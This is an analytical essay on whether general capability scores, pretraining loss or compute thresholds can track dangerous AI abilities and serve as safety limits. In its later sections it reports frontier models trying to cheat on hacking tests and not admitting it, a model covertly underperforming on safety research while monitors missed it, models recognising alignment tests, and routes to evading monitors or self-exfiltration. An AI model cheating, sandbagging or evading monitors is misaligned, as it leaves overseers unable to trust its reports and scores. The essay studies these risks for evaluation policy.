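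If a single factor explains everything two benchmarks have in common, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings on that factor. A coding test with a loading of 0.9 and a mathematics test with a loading of 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. If the measured correlation is 0.85, the tests have something else in common, and a second factor may be needed.

Principal component analysis is a close relative that tries to explain all the variation in the scores, including whatever is peculiar to one benchmark. If k benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share of the variation is

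(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

For 12 benchmarks that all correlate with each other at 0.79, the first component accounts for about 81% of the variance. A large first component therefore mostly reflects high correlations and doesn't explain them. Two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.79 will still put about one pair of models in five in opposite orders, if scores follow bell curves.

### Evidence for one dominant dimension

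*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, on 12 benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives the usual figure for people as 40–60%.

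The first two results are not fully independent, because both use scores from the same leaderboard, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The share of variation that the first component captures also depends on which benchmarks are included. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a more varied collection that includes video, computer games and operating a desktop. The first component captured only about half the variation in those scores, though Epoch AI had to estimate many that were missing.

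Zhu asked whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, measure anything a general score misses. Two standard tests gave opposite results.

The structural test checks whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. The first component accounted for as much variation as 9.53 of the 12 benchmarks, and the second for as much as 0.91. A second component can reach about 1.57 in random data of the same shape, so the test kept one factor and found nothing distinctive about the economic benchmarks.

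The predictive test measures how well a model's score on one economic benchmark can be predicted from its scores on the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven scores explained 77% of the variation in the score being predicted. Describing each model with three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%. The improvement was small but clear under the statistical methods that predicted best, but under another family of methods, three factors predicted worse than the average.

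The tests give different results because, with only 96 configurations, a second dimension must be large to be distinguishable from chance in the structural test, but a much smaller one can still improve predictions. The three-factor description also improved predictions for the benchmarks unrelated to paid work, so the extra information isn't specifically economic.

The structural test can also find one dominant dimension when a dangerous ability is completely unrelated to it. Suppose a thirteenth benchmark measured how well models deceive a monitor, and its results had no correlation with the other twelve. It would add a component worth exactly 1 benchmark, far below the test's threshold. The test would still find a single factor, with a first component worth 9.53 of the 13 benchmarks, or 73%. Factor analysis would detect the separate ability only if several benchmarks measured it.

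### The effect of release dates

If you tested children aged 5 to 15 on spelling and sprinting, the scores would be strongly correlated, because older children are better at both. Among ten-year-olds alone, the correlation might vanish. The same problem arises when comparing AI models, because newer ones are better at nearly everything.

In Zhu's data, release date alone explained about half the variation in the first factor. Adjusting every benchmark for release date cut the factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this cut is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Krakauer made a similar adjustment for 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%.

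Whether to adjust for release dates depends on the question. Someone who wants to know if next year's models will be better at hacking than this year's shouldn't remove the trend over time, because that trend is what they want to predict. A regulator choosing which of two new models to inspect is comparing models released at about the same time, so a general score will be less useful than the headline percentages suggest.

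Krakauer argues that the general factor is also getting weaker. The first component explained 92% of the variation on the five benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to laboratories starting to specialise after they had all been building bigger models with more data. That is plausible, but each of these periods contains only seven models. An even lower figure of 64%, for a later period and four benchmarks, comes from four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to test statistically. No second component passed the test in any period that had enough data.

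Krakauer also reports that once the first component is removed, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks have negative correlations, and takes this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But removing the component produces negative correlations by itself. If you subtract a pupil's average mark from each of their five marks, the results add up to zero, so a pupil who is above that average in French must be below it in something else. With five equally variable subjects, the average correlation is exactly −0.25, whatever the pupils are like. Krakauer's five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting an average. The average correlation afterwards was −0.24, which is therefore no evidence of a trade-off.

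### A second dimension

Epoch AI found a second component in its own data, though it was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents, for example by operating a computer, and bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". GPT-5 scored lowest.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce one large component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would be similar in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agents that write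 code and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

The difference between the two worlds matters to anyone worried about losing control of AI. In the deep world, a company that makes its model better at chemistry also makes it better at deceiving people, whether or not the company intends to. In the contingent world, the model would get better at deception only if something in training rewarded deception or a closely related skill. Even then, ordinary commercial training could teach dangerous skills, because commercial and dangerous work overlap. For example, a model that learns to find bugs in order to fix them has learned much of what a hacker needs.

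One way to tell the worlds apart is to give models a test that nobody has trained them for. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this when they adapted three psychological tests for ten AI models. The combined result correlated strongly (0.86) with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks, which fits the deep world. But one part, a picture version of Raven's matrices (puzzles in which you work out the missing shape in a grid), had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. In the six models with scores on both, the picture test had a correlation of 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract puzzles, so it wasn't just measuring noise. The picture test's two correlations are imprecise because they come from so few models.

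### From benchmarks to dangerous abilities

A capability index assumes the deep world, at least as an approximation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one to 179 models and 38 benchmarks using the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer adjusts all three until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, the formula predicts 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. Because benchmarks share models, the method can compare two models that never took the same test.

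The index predicts at least one result related to autonomy. It explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), while the typical single benchmark explained 62%. Escaping human control would be more like a long software task than an exam question, so this is evidence that one relevant ability rises with general capability. But the evidence is weaker than the 85% figure makes it seem. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* points out that the models with time horizons range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and that models so far apart will rank similarly on almost any test.

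Part of any correlation between hacking ability, as measured by Cybench, and the index comes from how the index is built. Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, is one of the index's 38 benchmarks, so a model that improves at Cybench also gets a higher index.

An index can also miss a dangerous specialised model. Epoch AI warns users of its index that highly specialised models may get low scores even if they are very capable in their field. Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe a model's capabilities, and found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves working out where a photograph was taken. If a criminal group trained a model only to break into computers, that model could score well below an ordinary AI office assistant.

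Benchmarks may resemble one another more than they resemble the abilities people worry about. Epoch AI calculated a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, but the categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". Most of these tests give a model a well-defined problem with a checkable answer and, like METR's tasks, have no opponent. Developers also train their models for the benchmarks they know customers look at, so scores could rise together because companies care about all of them.

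Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that even tests described as measuring intelligence poorly predict usefulness. In their comparison, models that scored higher on ARC-AGI were not necessarily preferred on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. They would rather drop the idea of intelligence and measure average performance over a wide range of tasks. That seems sensible for choosing an assistant, but someone still has to choose the tasks, and a list of useful ones might not include anything like evading a monitor.

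### Persuasion

Persuasion is a good test case because a system could persuade the people guarding it to give it access, and because researchers have measured persuasion in large experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of the models as it tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured a model's persuasiveness by how many points it moved people, compared with a control group.

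Larger models were more persuasive, scoring another 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. The increase was about 1.8 points when Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes identical later training, so differences in how companies finish their models don't explain the effect of size. This supports the view that persuasion rises with general capability, though size is only a rough stand-in for capability.

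Later training affected persuasiveness more than scale did. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points, while the trend predicts a gain of 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The more persuasive version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both probably much larger. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness among models whose developers had done the later training.

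Researchers made a small model more persuasive on purpose. They used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how much each reply would change somebody's mind. At every turn, the small model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model selected the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the persuasiveness of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the weaker version of GPT-4o, which had used roughly 50 times as much computing power in training. A safety team that tested only models near the top of a general ranking would have missed this small model.

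*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points and members of the public by 8.2. None of the 275 people whose persuasiveness the researchers estimated individually was reliably better than the AI.

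AI's advantage came from speed and volume. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it lost its lead over debaters who had since practised against it. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of people and AI models, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

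Matching coached debating champions at their own pace arguably takes a lot of general ability, but AI's advantage over the best humans seems to have come from typing quickly. Even a much less capable language model can do that, so a general score would be a poor guide to which models have this advantage.

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised them by 7 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to an earlier test of this kind because people often give to charity anyway. The comparison with a neutral chat deals with part of that objection, but giving pennies to a well-known charity isn't the same as acting against your own interests.

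It is also not much like talking a security guard out of a password, because the participants had no special reason to distrust the AI and nobody would punish them for changing their minds. The effects faded too. When the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, AI's effect on political attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. Fading would matter in an election campaign, but not if the AI only had to persuade someone to approve a request that afternoon.

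### Ability and propensity

Even a perfect measure of dangerous abilities would not show how often a model uses them. Cheating on tests gives some evidence of how often it might, because a model that breaks the rules to finish a task is doing something its overseers don't want.

The UK AI Security Institute gave five models hacking exercises with clear rules, running each model 475 times. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The differences among the three OpenAI models are small enough to be chance, so they don't show that each new version cheated more or less than the last. CyberScoop reports that the institute found the propensity to cheat was unrelated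 to capability, though five models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Gray Swan, a security startup, found much larger differences in the cheating rates it published in December 2026, which cover 25 scenarios. They can be set beside Artificial Analysis's capability rankings from November:

| Model | Capability rank | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 | 4.1% |
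| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2 | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | Below the top three | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Below the top three | 62.8% |

The most capable model cheated five times as often as the second most capable, and the two models that cheated most weren't among the most capable. If cheating were the danger, a regulator who inspected the most capable models first would start with the wrong ones. The two Gemini models also show that models from the same company can behave differently. Gray Swan's rates aren't comparable with the institute's because the tasks were different.

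Capability still affects how much harm a given propensity does. Suppose a model tries to cheat in 10% of runs and gets away with it in a fifth of those, so it succeeds in 2% of all runs. If its successor tries just as often but gets away with it four-fifths of the time, it succeeds in 8%. A steady rate of attempts can therefore hide a rise in successful cheating, a point that CyberScoop also makes. Asking models whether they cheated doesn't help much. The UK AI Security Institute found that the models it tested did not consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

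### Scores that understate ability

A test records what a system did, which may be less than it can do. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some safety research without telling anyone. OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10% when it was safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

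The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about work such as teaching other models to evade monitors. This motive is more sympathetic than wanting to look harmless, but it has the same effect on measurement. Somebody who saw only the safety version of the tasks would have underestimated the model's ability by more than a third, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed what was happening.

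Underperformance of this kind could make general and dangerous abilities look less closely related than they are. If models do their best at mathematics but underperform on tests of hacking or deception, their scores on those tests will rise more slowly than their abilities in those areas. A low score on a test of a dangerous ability is therefore reassuring only if the testers have good reason to think the model did its best. A model that cheats by finding a forbidden shortcut, by contrast, can appear better at the intended task than it is.

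### Best and dependable performance

Benchmark scores also depend on whether a model has to be right once or every time. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, has 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of each question.

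The difference could matter a great deal in a long plan. Suppose a plan has 20 steps that succeed or fail independently, and all of them must work. If each step has a 98% chance of success, the whole plan works 67% of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). At 86%, it works about 5% of the time. These figures aren't forecasts for real models, because models can often detect a mistake and go back, and because a score on easy questions isn't the success rate of a step in a plan.

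Reliability matters most when a system has to keep succeeding. A single careless message could expose an AI system that is trying to hide from a monitor for a year, so an unreliable system would probably fail, even if its best work was brilliant.

One success is enough when the harm is hard to undo and failed attempts do little to set the system back. For example, a model only needs to send a copy of itself once to a computer its developer can't reach. Repeated attempts make one success more likely, as in the example of a system 400 points behind its overseers. But running many copies at once may help less than that arithmetic implies, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. In Humanity's First Exam, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. If a plan depended on reading a picture that the model always misreads, every copy would fail.

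## Can one number set a safety limit?

Even a rough guide to dangerous abilities could be useful if AI companies agreed to hold back whenever a model reached a certain score. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models by how well they predict text and let the results inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called this measure an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

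### Pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Later training, much of it reinforcement learning, turns this "base model" into an assistant or agent. Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text it hasn't seen.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Then you do the same for every other token and average the results:

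L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i after reading everything before it. L is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is e^L.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to three correct tokens. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. The loss is their average, 1.39, and the perplexity is e raised to the loss, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

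Predicting text well can take real ability. For example, to predict the number after "the total is" on an invoice, a model has to add up the items.

### Pachocki's case for shared limits

Pachocki argues that the many techniques AI developers use are mostly ways of "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. If so, tracking pretraining should show where AI is heading. OpenAI therefore published the losses of its base models on a sample of its own source code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a level Pachocki associates with fluent conversation and the first ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) adds that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that OpenAI expects more transformative abilities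 between 0.70 and 0.68.

These differences look small, even as probabilities. A loss of 0.99 means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 37% (using the geometric mean), and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. But many tokens in computer code are easy to guess, so much of the improvement probably comes from the hard ones.

Earlier research supports a link between loss and ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes performed about equally well on a range of tasks if their losses were equal. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level. However, all the models compared used the same training text, tokens and basic design, which is not true of models from rival companies.

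Loss has other advantages as a warning sign. A benchmark score can't rise once a model answers every question correctly, but loss can keep falling. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, which matters if that stage is risky. A base model probably has less opportunity to hide its ability than a finished agent, which may recognise a test and do worse on purpose.

Under the proposal, each company would adopt a series of limits based on loss and other measurements. It would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. A loss of 0.70, for example, could determine when a company must stop, but not when it is ready to continue. That requires a measure of oversight, which is at least as hard to define as a measure of intelligence.

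It is also unclear where the limits should go. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Developers know what models could do at 0.91 and 0.76 because they built and examined them. No company has described 0.70 from experience, so a limit there would be a guess. A cautious group could still set a limit well short of unknown levels, but it would reflect how much caution people want rather than a measured level of danger.

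### Whose text, and which tokens?

A model's loss, averaged per token, can depend on how its developer divides text into tokens. Suppose the negative logarithms of the probabilities a model gives the tokens in a short passage add up to 25. If the passage has 25 tokens, the loss is 1. If another model divides the same passage into 20 longer tokens with the same total, its loss is 1.25. The two models predict the passage equally well, but a limit of 1.1 would treat them differently.

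Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. Anthropic's figures run from 0.313 for Claude 1, released in 2023, to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to a detailed account of Kaplan's post in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a higher loss than Claude 1, at 0.761, but Claude 1 is plainly not the better model. Kaplan says the trends can be compared but the figures can't be compared directly, because each company measured loss on its own code.

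Companies could agree on one collection of text and measure loss per character instead of per token. They would have to keep the text out of their training data, since a model that had memorised it would get an excellent score. Until they agree on something like this, each company can set limits on its own scale, but nobody can check that one company's limit is as strict as another's.

### A reversal of rank

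Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss doesn't register gains from later training. He compares loss with Anthropic's capability index, an internal version of the one Epoch AI fits to benchmark results. OpenAI's models give the clearest examples (a lower loss is better, and so is a higher index):

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
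| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. Most of that difference must come from after pretraining, when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering.

GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, meaning it predicts text better, but o3 scores 12 points higher on Epoch AI's index. That is a large gap, since only 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. Suppose OpenAI had promised not to go below a loss of 0.89 until its monitoring improved. It would have had to hold back GPT-4.5, the less capable model, but not o3. Any limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have had the same effect.

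Anthropic's models show the same thing without a change of rank. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the index. There is also one small reversal among its newer models, where an internal model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower index score (175.8 against 177.4).

A defender of Pachocki's proposal could say that loss measures a model's potential. If OpenAI had given GPT-4.5 the later training that o3 received, it might well have become the stronger model. Limiting potential is sensible if later training can be done quickly, because a company could otherwise build a very strong base model and make it dangerous within weeks. But the table also shows that people can badly underestimate the potential of a model with a given loss. Somebody who approved a loss of 0.904 after testing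 GPT-4o would have unknowingly approved o1 too.

### Ways to raise a score that should be low

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Kaplan expects this to happen with loss, because a company facing a limit would benefit from a base model that looked worse than it was.

A crude trick shows how easily loss can change. A developer could reserve 10% of the model's probability for a token that never occurs. Every correct token would then get 90% of its previous probability, which raises the loss by

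−ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105,

whatever the text. A loss of 0.761 would become 0.866, close to that of GPT-4.5, although the model would still put all the real tokens in the same order. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives an even more extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

An auditor would notice either trick. Kaplan's own examples are harder to object to, because a developer might have innocent reasons for them. Near the end of pretraining, developers usually reduce the size of each update to the model, which lowers the loss. A company could reduce it less and make up the difference during reinforcement learning. It could also train the model partly on something other than predicting the next token, or test it on text in an unfamiliar format.

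Kaplan argues that a capability index is harder to worsen on purpose than a model's loss. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a worse one costs a company almost nothing. To lower its index score, the company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results. That is mostly right, but index scores also depend on how hard the testers try. For example, Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones. A company that wanted a low score could choose weaker settings.

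### Pressure to use more reinforcement learning

A limit on one stage of training gives companies a reason to spend more on the other. Kaplan expects that, under a cap on loss, companies would train smaller base models much more heavily with reinforcement learning. They might also move some ordinary text prediction into the later stage, where the cap wouldn't apply.

He thinks this could be more dangerous than letting base models improve. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in the reward for one of them can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. He says faulty environments partly caused recent alignment incidents. In his experience, a stronger base model generalises better from training meant to make it behave well.

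Kaplan supports this with four models that Anthropic put through the same later training. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. The models with stronger base models did better. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaved better under testing. Kaplan accepts that the evidence is preliminary, and four models from one company couldn't settle the question.

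OpenAI found that, as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan grants this but replies that the models that monitor them can improve at the same rate. Whether they would keep up depends on the balance between an AI system and its overseers, which neither company's loss figures measure.

### What a cap would slow down

Loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 until then, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). This analysis for METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 OpenAI models. The first line falls by about 0.022 a year and the second by about 0.156.

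The acceleration means a limit would bind much sooner. OpenAI has an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732. Getting from there to 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, would take about 17 months at the old rate and about two and a half months at the new one.

These forecasts depend on a few recent data points. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the bend in the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it held back only a small amount of text for testing. Newer models might also have trained on more code, which would make loss on code exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov found similar results whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text, but he studied different models.

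Capability hasn't improved in step with pretraining loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that when reasoning models appeared in 2024, progress on three of four capability measures sped up to about two or three times the rate for other models. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved during that period. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little by this measure, though they came out almost three years apart. When loss started falling faster in 2026, capability scores didn't speed up by anything close to the same factor of seven. A cap on loss would therefore have done little to restrain one of the biggest recent jumps in AI ability.

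Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap. He took 19 reasoning models whose weights are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted the equation

index = a + b × loss + c × release date.

The value c is the yearly rise in the capability index among models with equal loss. It came to 6.9 points, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year that the best open models gained overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that pattern held under a cap, two years of progress would add about 14 points instead of 27.

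Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress, assuming the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, which he isn't sure of. The estimate also comes from a period without a cap, when developers could improve both stages of training. If they could no longer improve pretraining, they would probably put more money and talent into everything else, so the actual slowdown could be smaller. Still, Ivanov says halving the rate is better than doing nothing and might even be the right amount.

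A pause in pretraining wouldn't stop research into pretraining either. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's concern that laboratories could use the pause to find better ways to train models. Models might then improve very quickly once laboratories were allowed to cross the limit.

### Several measures instead of one

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add other measures:

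- a general capability index for the finished model
- internal tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far people are still involved in that research.

He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised. The evaluators could then test models that the public never sees. Another safeguard would be for a company to wait after it finishes training a new model before using it to help develop the next one.

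Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic had already begun in September to publish measures of how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee autonomous agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

The test of whether a model can evade monitors is the most relevant to human control, because it directly measures an ability that counts for little in a broad average. Pachocki's proposal also allows for measurements other than loss, so he and Kaplan disagree less than they first seem to, and mainly over which measure should be central.

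Companies would still have to decide how to combine the results. If they averaged them, a model that was excellent at evading monitors could pass because its loss was unremarkable. If they stopped whenever any one measure crossed its limit, they wouldn't need weights, but they would stop more often by mistake. With four measures that each have an independent 5% chance of flagging a harmless model, at least one false alarm would occur

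1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

of the time. That may be an acceptable price if each alarm leads to a closer look and not to a long ban.

### Training compute and the current rules

Lawmakers have mostly chosen a simpler number, the amount of computing used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model doesn't deserve the label, and the European Commission can apply the label to a model that used less computing.

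California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. California's law counts reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pretraining, so its measure, unlike loss, covers both stages. Developers above the threshold must, among other things, publish how they will assess and manage catastrophic risks. None of these laws forbids crossing its threshold. They use it to decide which developers must take precautions, which is much easier than deciding when a model is too dangerous to build.

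A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text would need

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵

operations, which is above the European line but below the American ones. If researchers then found a way to reach the same ability with an eighth of the computing, the next such model would need only 7.5 × 10²⁴ and would be below both.

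According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, often much less, even though some of them were among the most capable in the world. Kaplan thinks that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in a single training run. Anthropic has been asking lawmakers since June to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. That would help for a while, but with better methods, developers would eventually be able to train highly capable models below the new threshold too.

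Computing power is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and outsiders have some chance of checking it. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Loss tracks what a model can do more closely, but a regulator would have to look inside the company to confirm it.

### Tests for specific dangers

Another option is to test for the specific abilities people fear instead of using general measures. Many AI companies have published safety frameworks that name such abilities in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical training to create and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for this, researchers could ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with a model's help and some without, and compare how often they succeed. If novices succeed much more often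 with the model, the company needs stronger safeguards before it can go ahead.

A test like this avoids the reversal between GPT-4.5 and o3 because it examines the model after all its training, regardless of how the developer produced the ability. It can also catch a specialised model with a poor general score.

But such tests are slow, and they cover only dangers that somebody thought of, so an undiscovered ability could cause trouble long before anyone tests for it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety research, has warned that rules of this kind depend on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect. An unusual fall in loss, by contrast, gives some warning that a model may have abilities nobody has looked for.

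Tests of how a model behaves have an extra problem, because a model that recognises an alignment test could behave well until the test is over. METR's *Notes* include a study from November 2026 by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, who had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Measuring loss avoids this problem, but only because loss contains no information about how the finished model will behave.

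### Ruling danger out

If danger requires several conditions together, a metric for one of them can be more useful when the score is low. A car without an engine won't hit anyone at high speed, whoever is driving, but a powerful engine doesn't necessarily make a car dangerous.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI systems score above some capability limit. Ten of the 1,000 are dangerous, and all ten are above the limit. A score below the limit then rules out danger, but a system that scores above it has only a 5% chance of being dangerous.

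METR accepted an argument of this type in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They could be fairly confident that the models were unable to cause a catastrophe without being confident that the models were well behaved.

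The argument works only if people can trust a low score. Suppose two of the ten dangerous systems in the example hide their abilities and score below the limit. A system below the limit then has a 2 in 802 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.25%. That is still much lower than the chance for a system above the limit, but it may be far too high if the harm would be catastrophic and companies run thousands of copies.

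Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) depends on a similar assumption. Its argument about misalignment starts with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it lists as a limitation that they may be stronger than the company believes. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light, since they relied on Anthropic's internal report and ran no tests of their own.

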